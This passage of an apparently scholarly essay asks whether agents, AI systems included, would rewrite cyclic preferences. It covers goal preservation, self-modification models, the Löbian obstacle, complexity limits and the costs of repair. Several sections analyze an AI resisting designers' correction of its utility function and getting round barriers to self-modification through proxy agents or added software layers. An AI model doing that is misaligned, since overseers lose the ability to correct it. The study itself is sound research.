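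Southan and colleagues distinguish between means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on the first. Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She never failed at a goal she had, because on Monday she had not yet missed any cake, and by Tuesday eating it was no longer her goal. The paper claims that abandoning a goal would not be instrumentally irrational. Southan stresses that the paper does not predict that agents will do this, and that keeping a goal usually does help an agent to achieve it.

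A critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The work takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal before she finishes. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and knows she must keep the goal to get one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that an agent can rationally set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic thought this missed the point, because an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, whether or not it ever fails.

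Another participant in the discussion set out two ways for an agent to judge its future:

- by its present values: E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]
- by its values at each time: E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, Vₜ is how the agent values states at that time, V₀ is how it values them now, and E is the expected value of the sum over time. The first kind of agent resists changes to its goals, while the second would like to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. Southan replied that the argument assumes neither formula, because abandoning a goal can be permissible without satisfying anything. The critics' underlying complaint was that someone who doesn't mind whether a goal is achieved later hardly has that goal.

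The critics have the stronger case about predicting what an agent will do. An agent that wants the wall to be blue on Wednesday, and can see that losing this goal would prevent it, has a motive to press the button, however we would describe an agent that didn't. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving desires, even among agents whose basic desires are chosen at random, though a bias allows exceptions.

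The dean's candidate can judge the future by their present preferences or by the preferences they will have at the time, and both cause trouble. Their present preferences give them a reason to prevent later losses, but also Bales's reason to object to whichever repair they choose. Judging by their later preferences removes that objection, but then the easiest solution is to come to prefer whatever contract they hold and to care less about money. Judging this way doesn't lead them to aim for a sensible trade-off between rank and pay.

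### The same step, with a safer result

Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, also predicts that an advanced AI would find an incoherence in its own design and modify itself to remove it. But he rejects Omohundro's alarming picture of such systems and expects the change to make them more stable and probably safer.

Loosemore considers a machine with the goal of making people happy, which decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Its programmers protest that this is not what they meant. The machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong, but its design makes it treat its conclusions as beyond question. This contradiction, rather than a preference cycle, is the incoherence he has in mind. He argues that no superintelligent machine could overlook it. One that regularly ignored evidence of its own mistakes would be unlikely to have become superintelligent.

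He has reason to expect a competent machine to resolve the contradiction by no longer treating itself as infallible, because the evidence that any reasoner can make mistakes is overwhelming. The candidate, however, has no comparable evidence against any one of their three preferences.

Still, a machine that admitted it could be wrong would not have to give up the drip. It might recheck its reasoning, confirm that the drip produces what its goal defines as happiness, and carry on. To stop, it would also have to care about what its programmers meant, and a machine can be consistent without caring about that.

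## What must an agent be able to do to rewrite its preferences?

Once an agent has decided which preference to give up, it must still be able to find whatever produces the unwanted choice, change it, predict what else the change will do, and make the change last.

Suppose the dean's candidate leaves the bargaining to a computer program with a single rule: if the salaries of two contracts differ by $750 or less, choose the one with the higher rank, and otherwise choose the one with the higher pay. The program has the same cyclic preferences as the candidate, because only A and C differ enough in salary for it to choose by pay. Suppose also that the program has detected the cycle and its goal is to prefer A to C from now on.

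The program has to find the $750 limit, which is easy if a programmer wrote the rule in code. But the program might be a neural network that learned to imitate the candidate's past decisions. Its choices would then depend on millions of numbers adjusted together during training, and perhaps no single number acts as the limit, so the program could identify the behavior to stop without being able to find what to change.

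Even if an agent finds the limit, it may not have permission to change it. A program can often read a settings file that only its owner can edit.

If the program does have permission, it could raise the limit to $1,200. It would then prefer A to C, and the three contracts would no longer form a cycle. But suppose the dean adds contract D, a lectureship at $6,500. The program now prefers A to B ($500 apart), B to D ($1,000 apart) and D to A ($1,500 apart), which is a new cycle. Any higher limit would fail in the same way on a long enough series of posts. Deleting the comparison of pay would remove all these cycles, but the program would then take a professorship at $1 a year over any lower post. The program must be able to foresee such effects to tell whether a change repairs its preferences or adds a new flaw.

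Finally, the candidate may reinstall the program every night from a master copy, which resets the limit to $750. The old preference could also return without anyone restoring it, if the program keeps learning from a log of choices it made under the old rule.

### Judging a change by present or future goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can easily find and change their own goals. Each action in their model has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the agent's next policy (its complete rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function. The agent can make any modification at any step. A real system would have less power than this, but the main result, that a certain kind of agent will not misuse this power, also covers agents with less of it.

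Let uₖ be the agent's utility function at step k, which gives scores from 0 to 1, and let hₖ be everything that has happened by then. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. At step t, a hedonistic agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ),

which scores each later step with the utility function that it will have by then. An ignorant agent and a realistic agent both maximize the expected value of

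Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ),

which scores every step with the present function. They differ in how they predict the future. The ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will make all the later choices, whatever modifications it carries out. The realistic agent takes into account that its modified self will make them.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later choices to come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
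| Hedonistic | Its future utility functions | Either policy, with the same result | It has an incentive to make its goals trivial |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its current policy | It may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its modified policy | It makes only harmless changes |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first result with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. Entering the command is optimal for a hedonistic agent, since it then expects the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), without winning another game. A realistic agent would not enter it, because its later self would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to plans that differ only in how they modify it, so it may adopt a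 terrible policy.

According to the theorem about realistic agents, if an agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its current utility function, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by that function. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had proved something similar for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues extended the result to agents that break ties in any way. They concluded that Omohundro's drive to preserve goals works only if an agent can anticipate the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

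All three agents start with a utility function, but the candidate's program has none because its preferences are cyclic. The theorem therefore explains why an already coherent agent would stay as it is, but it doesn't show that an incoherent agent would become coherent.

The model also assumes that the agent's observations depend only on its outward actions, never on its modifications. This leaves out a dean who can inspect the program's code and stops making offers once the cycle is gone. It also leaves out an exception that Omohundro, in his March 2008 lecture, credited to Carl Shulman. An agent might add a taste for revenge to its utility function and show this to its rivals to deter them from harming it. In both cases the agent gains because others can see its preferences, and the theorem does not cover this reason for changing them.

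### Why an agent may be unable to prove that its successor is sound

An agent that rewrites itself is in effect building a successor, and it may want a proof that the successor will pursue the right goal. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) examined agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The simplest version of this setup runs into a problem they call the Löbian obstacle.

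1. The agent acts only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal, and its successor will follow the same rule.
2. The agent can't check the successor's actions one at a time, because it doesn't know what situations the successor will meet. It needs a general argument: the successor will act only on what it has proved, and whatever it proves is true.
3. If the successor reasons from the same axioms as the agent, the last part of this argument amounts to "whatever I can prove is true".
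4. Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that include basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.
5. An agent that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

The agent can sometimes prove that a weaker set of axioms is sound, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

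An agent that insists on proof that its reasoning is sound faces the same obstacle whether or not it repairs the cycle, so the obstacle isn't really a reason to avoid editing. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent can't affirm the soundness of its own reasoning before the modification either. If it leaves itself alone, it still has to rely on a later self whose reasoning it can't prove sound.

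Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. An agent can also accept a standard weaker than proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time, but these agents already maximize expected utility. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) discusses logical inductors, idealized reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they think longer. A logical inductor can trust its later conclusions to be accurate, within limits on how precisely it knows what they will be.

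The candidate's program would need to be confident in its edit, but not certain, because it would make only one. It could test an edited copy on sample contracts, including D, before replacing itself. An agent that intends to modify itself many times has to be more careful, because small risks add up. If each edit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the agent has only about a 37% chance of keeping them intact through a million edits.

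### Notes, successors and requests

An agent that can't edit itself directly may have other ways to change its later choices. Omohundro thought barriers against self-modification would not hold for long. He expected a system without access to its own code to treat the barrier as a problem to solve, if changing itself would serve its goals. He suggested that a system designed to be averse to changing itself could still build proxy agents to do the modified computations, or add a new layer of software on top of itself and modify that.

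The simplest indirect route is for the program to save a note telling it to take A over C, and to read the note before every decision. It would not need to find the $750 limit or get permission to change it. On the behavioural reading of preference, a program that always obeyed the note would prefer A to C. But the change would last only as long as the program kept the note, read it and followed it. If someone deleted the file, the program would go back to C, so a note is a less secure repair than an edit to the rule.

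A program could also help to train a successor, for example by writing thousands of sample decisions in which A beats C. Training would adjust the successor's internal numbers without anyone having to know which of them matter. But it would be hard to predict what else the successor would learn from the examples. It might learn, for instance, that rank always matters more than pay. This route also leaves the present program unchanged, so it can satisfy only a program that has preferences about what its successor does.

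Finally, the program could report the cycle to its developers and ask them to remove it. It would then only need to detect and describe the cycle, because the developers have the access, the testing tools and control of the master copy. But they would also decide whether to make the change and which preference to remove.

### When developers make the repair

If the developers found the cycle themselves, nobody needs to consult the program. Who decides on a repair, and by what standard, matters for Omohundro's prediction. An agent makes its own repair when it chooses the change because of what it prefers, even if it needs help to carry it out. When the developers decide, the change reflects what they want from their product. They need not face the deadlock over which preference to give up, because they can have their own view of which contract the program should take.

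Bales expects the pressure towards coherence to come mainly from outside the agent. He summarises Omohundro as arguing that AI systems can modify themselves more easily than people can because they consist of code. Bales sets this argument aside because it is unclear to him whether we should expect such self-modification, and he does not argue the point further. The example of the neural network suggests one reason for doubt, which is that an agent could be able to copy and overwrite its code without knowing which part of it produces a preference.

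Bales focuses instead on the work people do to make systems more capable, and on selection, since developers and customers keep the systems that perform well and abandon the others. He also expects AI to help by generating training data and discovering better training algorithms. A system can become more coherent in all these ways without wanting to, or even noticing that it had a flaw.

This kind of pressure is less thorough than the self-examination Omohundro had in mind. Developers mostly correct flaws that show up in tests or in use, much as natural selection and markets act only on weaknesses that matter at the time. Bales notes that current systems develop in a training environment, so we might expect them to resemble expected-utility maximizers mainly in situations similar to their training. A new model that is more coherent than the last is therefore weak evidence for Omohundro's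 prediction, unless we also know who made it more coherent and why.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to replace a badly specified utility function. An agent whose utility function was meant to change as it learned would have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns. Developers might therefore find it easier to correct an agent's preferences before it becomes coherent.

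### AI systems that help to build AI systems

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that agents can run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. But it says "we are not there yet" on a system that could autonomously design and develop its own successor.

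AI was generating 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, with engineers approving it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on one of the company's models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It concluded that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved.

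Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave AI more credit a few weeks later in an interview with the *Financial Times*. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve AI systems, a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their faster release. The systems help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own, and he said that people would keep oversight of it. His account is compatible with the October report if AI helps a great deal with particular tasks while other steps still limit the overall pace.

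This evidence is mainly about changing capabilities. The AI systems write and test code for goals that people have set, and none of these accounts describes a system that found a conflict in its own preferences and decided to remove it. But some of the same methods could also change preferences. For example, a system that generates training data for its successor could influence what the successor prefers as well as what it can do.

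Capabilities are also easier to check than preferences. Engineers can time a new training program against the old one and keep the faster one, and an AI system could do the same. Testing can show whether an edited program now takes A over C, but not whether that is an improvement until someone has decided which contract the program ought to prefer.

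## Can an agent with limited computation make its preferences coherent?

The candidate's program could stop preferring C to A by changing one number. An agent with thousands of options may have full access to its code and still lack the time to work out which changes to make. It can adopt some coherent ranking almost at once, but finding the one closest to its present preferences can take far longer, and so can choosing coherently when many decisions affect one another.

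### Easy and hard problems

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. With 100 options, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰, which no computer could finish. For some problems, we know only slow algorithms, although checking a proposed answer is easy. One example, from Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone with the list of friendships can check a proposed group, but no known method finds one significantly faster than trying every group. NP is the class of problems whose answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for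 every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP that was still open in December 2026.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) points out that good tools can now solve or closely approximate many of the NP-hard problems that come up in practice.

### Any coherent ranking is cheap

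The candidate could rank the dean's contracts alphabetically, giving A a utility of 3, B a utility of 2 and C a utility of 1, and value every gamble at its probability-weighted average utility. These preferences satisfy all four axioms, and the dean can't money-pump the candidate. The method takes one step per contract and would work for a million contracts, but it ignores what the candidate cares about.

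An agent can be less careless with little extra computation. It can put two options in the same group whenever a chain of preferences leads from each to the other. A preference between options in different groups is never part of a cycle, so the agent can keep all of these preferences and choose an arbitrary order only within each group. A candidate who prefers all three contracts to unemployment would keep that preference. Sorting options into groups takes very little time. *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, by Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, gives a consistency test that runs in quadratic time. But if most of an agent's options fall into one large group, the agent still has to decide how to order them.

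### The closest coherent ranking

Suppose the candidate's program still has its original $750 limit when the dean adds contract D, the lectureship at $6,500. The program then has six preferences:

- by rank: A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ D
- by pay: C ≻ A, D ≻ B and D ≻ A

The six preferences contain three cycles: A → B → C → A, B → C → D → B, and A → B → C → D → A. If the program deals with the cycles one at a time, it might start by reversing C ≻ A. That leaves B, C and D in a cycle, so it might then reverse C ≻ D, which gives the ranking D, A, B, C. But B ≻ C belongs to all three cycles, so reversing that preference alone removes them all and gives the ranking C, D, A, B.

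Finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle is the minimum feedback arc set problem. The program could try all 24 possible rankings of four contracts, but twenty contracts have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Better algorithms need only about 2ⁿ steps for n contracts, which is manageable for 20 contracts but infeasible for 100. The problem is NP-hard, even for an agent that has a preference between every two options. It is at least as hard if the agent weights its preferences by strength and tries to minimize the total weight of those it gives up.

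An agent may settle for an approximate answer. If it has a preference between every two options, polynomial-time algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum number of reversals, though the time they need rises steeply as the percentage shrinks. The problem is harder if the agent has no preference between some pairs of options. Researchers had shown that if the unique games conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to stay within any fixed multiple of the minimum for every set of preferences, unless P = NP. OpenAI's October 2026 release of AI proofs, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), included a computer-checked proof of that conjecture.

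Even a good approximation may not give the agent what it wanted. The two repairs of the program differ by only one in the number of preferences they reverse, but one ranks contract C first and the other ranks it last.

### Which choices to blame

An agent that knows its preferences mainly from the record of its past choices might discard some choices as mistakes instead of reversing preferences. Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, gave a method for finding every consistent set of choices to which no other choice can be added without creating a cycle. The size of the largest such set measures how consistent the whole record is. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, worked out how hard this measure and two others are to calculate. The same researchers worked out how hard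 several versions of Echenique and colleagues' money pump index are to calculate in a separate comment on it.

| What the agent calculates | How hard it is |
|---|---|
| One allowance for error, the same for every purchase | Polynomial time |
| A separate allowance for each purchase, as small as possible in total | NP-hard |
| The largest consistent set of purchases | NP-hard, even to approximate within a constant factor |
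| The largest or smallest money pump index in the record | Polynomial time |
| The mean or median money pump index | Computationally hard |

The single allowance corresponds to the consistency score e in the supermarket study. An agent can find it by running the fast cycle test at different values of e. Separate allowances are harder to find because the agent must choose which purchases to excuse, and excusing one may make it unnecessary to excuse another.

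A variation on the proof by Cherchye and colleagues turns Fortnow's Facebook problem into a shopping record. Each user makes one purchase, buying a unit of their own good at a price of 1 when their friends' goods cost 2 each and everyone else's cost almost nothing. The purchases of two strangers conflict, because each passed over the other's good when it was cheaper. There is no such conflict between friends, who each found the other's good too expensive. A set of purchases is therefore consistent exactly when the users who made them are all friends with each other, and an algorithm that quickly found the largest consistent set would also find the 300 friends.

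Few shoppers face prices like these. The typical inconsistent household in the study by Echenique and colleagues had so few conflicts that anyone could find the smallest correction by hand. For larger records, *Computing Revealed Preference Goodness of fit Measures with Integer Programming* (Demuynck and Rehbeck, 2021) uses integer programming, a general technique for hard optimization problems. The hardness results matter most for an agent with a long record and many overlapping cycles. Such an agent can easily measure how inconsistent it is and still be unable to find the smallest repair.

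### Making many decisions at once

A coherent agent must also act on its preferences. Suppose an investor's utility is the square root of their total income, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. The investor must choose one version of each of two assets. For both assets, one version pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and the other pays $1 if the same coin lands tails. Choosing heads for both gives a 50% chance of $2, for an expected utility of ½√2, or about 0.71. Choosing heads for one and tails for the other guarantees $1, for a utility of 1. The two versions are equally good on their own, so the investor has to consider the assets together.

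With 50 such assets, the investor has only 100 versions to read about, but they form more than 10¹⁵ combinations. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) asks which utility functions an agent can maximize in such situations. The agent chooses a list of uncertain amounts (X₁, …, Xₙ), where Xᵢ might be the income from asset i. It must be able to handle any menu of two gambles, and any menu that lets it choose each Xᵢ separately from a short list. The amounts may depend on the same events, as with the coin. An agent is rational in this model if it always maximizes the expected value of one continuous utility function, and tractable if an algorithm can make its choices in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description.

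Theorem 1 covers symmetric agents, which do not care which asset a given income comes from. If P ≠ NP, a rational, tractable and symmetric agent must have a utility function of the form

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

Such an agent can make each decision without looking at the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. If it also cares only about total income, f has to be a straight line, which makes the agent indifferent to risk. It would value a 50% chance of $2 the same as $1 for certain. An investor with the square-root utility function therefore can't maximize it on every menu in polynomial time.

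The proof shows that an agent able to do more could solve an NP-hard problem. Suppose a dinner host has many yes-or-no decisions to make, such as whether to serve fish and whether to play music. Each guest has two wishes and will be content if the host grants at least one. Pleasing as many guests as possible is NP-hard. This becomes an investment problem if each decision is an asset with a "yes" version and a "no" version, and an investor must pick one version of each. A guest is then drawn at random, and a version pays $1 if that guest wished for it. An investor who cares only about whether at least one asset pays will choose the versions that make a random guest most likely to be content, which solves the host's problem. Camara adjusts the payments so that a similar construction works for every symmetric utility function that is not a sum of separate parts.

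Without symmetry, an agent can manage some links between decisions. Camara imagines a consumer choosing a place to live, some sunscreen and a winter coat. The consumer can work out the best sunscreen and the best coat for each place, then compare the places. Adding a hundred more products would add a hundred small problems for each place, but the consumer would not have to compare every combination of products.

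To generalize this, Camara draws a graph with one point per decision and a line between any two decisions that the agent can't evaluate separately. The graph's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest cluster, with every point joined to every other, that can be made by deleting points and merging neighbours. In the consumer's graph, the only lines run between the place and each product, so this number stays the same however many products the shop adds. Camara proved that maximization is tractable on menus of separate decisions if the Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions, utilities are easy to compute, and the agent has a crib sheet of polynomial length for each size of menu.

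Theorem 2 is the converse, that nothing less separable is tractable. It assumes a strengthened form of the exponential time hypothesis, which roughly states that a standard type of logic puzzle takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's models disproved the hypothesis in October 2026, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026), so the strengthened form is also false and Theorem 2 loses its premise. Camara also proved a weaker limit that still holds if no polynomial-time algorithm can solve NP-hard problems, even with hints prepared in advance for each problem size. Under this limit, the Hadwiger number of a tractable agent can't grow as fast as any fixed power of the number of decisions, such as its square root. Theorem 1 is unaffected. The practical effect may also be small, since Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's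 *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat the standard method for solving such puzzles.

### When coherence costs more than it saves

The investor could still be coherent by maximizing something easier than the square root of total income. A menu from Camara's proofs, here with 100 assets, shows what the investor might lose by doing so. There are 102 equally likely states of the world. Each asset comes in a common version, which pays $1 in states 101 and 102, and a private version, which pays $1 in a single state where no other asset pays.

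An investor who decides asset by asset always takes the common version, because it is twice as likely to pay. The investor then has a 2-in-102 chance of $100 and otherwise gets nothing, for an expected utility of 2 × 10/102, or about 0.20. The best plan is to take the common version once and the private version 99 times, which pays exactly $1 in 101 of the 102 states and has an expected utility of about 0.99. Deciding asset by asset yields about a fifth of the best plan's expected utility, and with 10,000 assets it would yield only about 2%.

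A simple incoherent method does much better. A greedy investor goes through the assets in order and chooses the version of each that adds most to expected utility, taking the earlier choices as given and falsely assuming that the remaining assets will pay nothing. The investor takes the common version of the first asset. A second common version would raise the income in two states from $1 to $2, adding 2 × (√2 − 1), or 0.83, to the sum of utilities over the 102 states, while a private version would add 1. The investor therefore takes the private version of every remaining asset, which is the best plan.

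Theorem 4 generalizes the comparison to many goals, including the square root of total income. For these goals, no agent that is both rational and tractable can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible payoff as the number of decisions grows. The greedy method guarantees at least half, provided that more is never worse and that returns diminish. Camara calls this a choice trilemma, because an agent with such a goal can be any two of rational, tractable and approximately optimal, but not all three. The theorem relies on the crib-sheet assumption. One step of its proof uses Theorem 2, but Camara's weaker limit appears to be enough for that step.

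The greedy method violates Continuity, because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. Gustafsson could find no true money pump for this axiom, so the violation need not expose the investor to a sure loss. Camara also describes an agent that computes both the coherent choice and the greedy one, then takes whichever better serves its real goal. On menus of separate decisions, this agent never does worse than the coherent agent and sometimes does better, but it violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. An agent that started out coherent would therefore have a reason to rewrite itself into an incoherent one, the opposite of what Omohundro predicted. This reason is strongest for agents that face many linked gambles. The theorem compares payoffs from single menus, so it doesn't show how much a trader could later take from the incoherent agent.

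### Can an agent behave as if it had done the calculation?

If an agent's choices always match the solution of an intractable problem, then the agent has solved that problem by some method, and the problem was not intractable after all. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) make this argument in *Uncertainty and computational complexity* to reject a defence often given for expected utility theory, that the theory is only about choices and so an agent need not be able to do the calculations. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara makes the same point about people. If someone could choose this well, we could write hard problems in science and industry as menus and get the answers from their choices.

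The reply holds for agents that are supposed to maximize a computationally hard utility function on every menu. Bossaerts and colleagues also make the broader claim that merely having complete preferences is intractable, because there are too many options to compare. They calculate that ten goods form 1,024 possible baskets and require more than 100 million comparisons, but 1,024 baskets form only 523,776 pairs. An agent that accepts a simple ranking can also have complete preferences with little computation. If it gives each good a value and adds the values up, it has a preference between any two baskets without having to list them all.

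Their main example is the knapsack problem, in which a person must pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. In one version, there are ten items and the limit is 265. Packing the items with the most value per unit of weight first, until the next one doesn't fit, gives a total value of 322. The best set contains three items, weighs 265 and is worth 375. In an experiment by Murawski and Bossaerts, participants had five minutes to solve each of several knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items. About 77% found the best set when this packing rule led straight to it. Only about 7% found it in the hardest problems, where they had to pack the right four items before the rule would lead to the rest. Participants put more effort into the harder problems but almost never used the full five minutes.

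A computer can check all 4,096 subsets of 12 items in an instant, so only much larger problems will be hard for machines. The experiment also measures how well people pursue a goal they were given, not whether their own preferences are coherent. Still, it supports the view that a problem's computational difficulty limits what real decision makers do.

Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reviews two decades of such research and finds that both effort and performance vary with the difficulty of the particular problem. People don't treat the resulting uncertainty as rational decision theory prescribes, but they don't simply avoid it either. They also don't seem to decide in advance how much effort a hard choice deserves, and early brain signals don't correlate with how hard the problem turns out to be. If artificial agents are similar, they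 may begin searching for the best repair without knowing whether they have enough computation to finish.

### Settling for less

An agent can make a hard problem easier by describing it more coarsely. The investor could sort the 100 assets into 20 groups of five and maximize the sum of the square roots of the groups' incomes. Each group has only 32 combinations to check. On the menu with common and private versions, the investor would take one common version per group and reach about 88% of the best expected utility. This investor is fully coherent, but has a utility function that ignores links between groups. If the menu instead offered a choice on only one asset from each group, grouping would not help, and the investor would get 43% of the best expected utility.

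Another response is to accept approximate answers. Camara considers an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. An agent could stop the algorithm after a minute and, if it hadn't finished, choose something else. The agent would then no longer be rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time, even though stopping seems sensible. Camara concludes that we need a more flexible definition of rationality.

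Bossaerts and colleagues object that many hard problems are also hard to approximate. This is true of some problems, including the search for the largest consistent set of purchases, but not of their knapsack problem, for which polynomial-time algorithms can get as close to the best value as one likes. *Approximation complexity and human decision-making*, from the University of Melbourne, reports that people's decisions also get worse as problems become harder to approximate.

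An agent might also be coherent only in the situations that matter, much as Bales expects AI systems to be coherent mainly in situations like their training. Camara's model allows this, because an agent can memorize the best choice for any finite list of menus and remain tractable. But each memorized choice takes time and memory, somebody has to decide which menus to include, and an exploiter would look for menus that are not on the list.

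An agent doesn't need to memorize the dean's offers, however, because each one is a choice between two contracts. Camara notes that with two or three options an agent can calculate the expected utility of each, even if its utility function is not a sum of separate parts. The hardness of large problems therefore doesn't justify going round a cycle of three contracts.

An agent that compares pairs of options exactly but only approximates the best choice from a large menu can still lose money. Suppose it picks a mediocre set of investments from a large menu, and a trader with a faster computer finds a better set. The trader can sell the agent that set for a fee, although the agent could have chosen it for free. But the agent accepts only if the new set is better even after the fee, so each trade raises its utility. The trader eventually runs out of improvements to sell, whereas the dean can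 keep selling the same three contracts until the candidate runs out of money.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues used a similar distinction to define logical induction, a standard for beliefs. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Before calculating the millionth digit of π, a reasoner might reasonably give a 10% chance that it is 7. It would then set a price of 10 cents to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7. A perfectly coherent reasoner would already know the answer and set the price at zero or $1. Logical induction requires only that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from the reasoner over time while risking a limited amount. Traders may profit from particular mistakes, as long as the reasoner learns fast enough to keep those profits from growing without limit.

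The standard is about beliefs, and extending it to preferences would take further work. If we apply it loosely to the dean's office, a candidate who lost $60 and then learned to refuse would meet it, but one who kept paying would not. The standard sets no general limit on how much a reasoner may lose before it learns. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets the standard, but it is far too slow to use in practice.

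## When is repair worth more than tolerating the losses?

An agent that can repair its preferences still has to decide whether the repair is worthwhile. It could instead keep its preferences and either tolerate the losses or follow a blocking rule.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose the dean's candidate expects n encounters a year with people who can exploit the cycle, loses L each time, and expects this to go on for T years. Then

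cost of tolerance = n × L × T.

To repair the cycle, the candidate must find the flaw (the audit), change the preference (the edit) and give up whatever the old preference was worth to them. There is also a probability p that the edit goes wrong and does damage D:

cost of repair = audit + edit + value of the preference given up + p × D.

A blocking rule takes effort to follow, prevents some good trades, and misses some share m of the losses:

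cost of a rule = upkeep + forgone trades + m × (n × L × T).

These figures are invented. Each encounter costs $60, as the dean's original routine did, and the candidate looks five years ahead. The audit costs $100, the edit costs $200, and the preference given up is worth $150. A bad edit would cost $100,000. The rule costs $250 in upkeep and forgone trades over the five years, and fails to prevent a tenth of the losses.

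| Encounters a year | Risk of a bad edit | Tolerance | Rule | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | $1,200 | $370 | $1,450 |
| 4 | 0.1% | $1,200 | $370 | $550 |
| 40 | 0.1% | $12,000 | $1,450 | $550 |

In the first row, tolerating the losses costs less than repair because the risk of a bad edit accounts for $1,000 of repair's $1,450 cost. The two would cost the same if that risk were 0.75%. In the second row, the risk is lower and repair costs less than tolerance. The rule costs less than either in both rows. A safer edit would not change this, since even a perfectly safe repair would cost $450. The rule costs least because it misses only a small share of the losses. If it missed a quarter of them, it would cost $550, the same as repair in the second row.

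In the third row, the best choice depends on the number of encounters. Repair costs the same however often the dean calls, while the rule still lets through a tenth of the losses, which are now much larger in total. With a 0.1% risk, the candidate does best to tolerate the losses if they expect fewer than about one encounter a year, to follow the rule if they expect between one and ten, and to repair if they expect more than ten. With a 1% risk, repair doesn't match the rule until forty encounters a year.

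The value of a repair also depends on how long the agent will operate. At four encounters a year, the cycle costs $240 annually, so a $550 repair takes more than two years to pay for itself. An AI system that its developers will replace within a year has little reason to make the repair.

The loss per encounter depends on the flaw. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, describes an agent with preferences like those in the Allais paradox. The agent holds a 10% chance of $1 million and pays a penny to swap it for a 9% chance of $5 million. The exploiter then rolls the first of two ten-sided dice, and nine times out of ten the agent is certain to win nothing. Otherwise, it faces a choice between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, and it pays another penny to swap back. The agent loses 1.1 cents on average,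 or 22 cents over twenty encounters. An exploiter would charge more if he could, but at a penny per swap the losses are too small to justify either the rule or the repair.

### The risk of a bad edit

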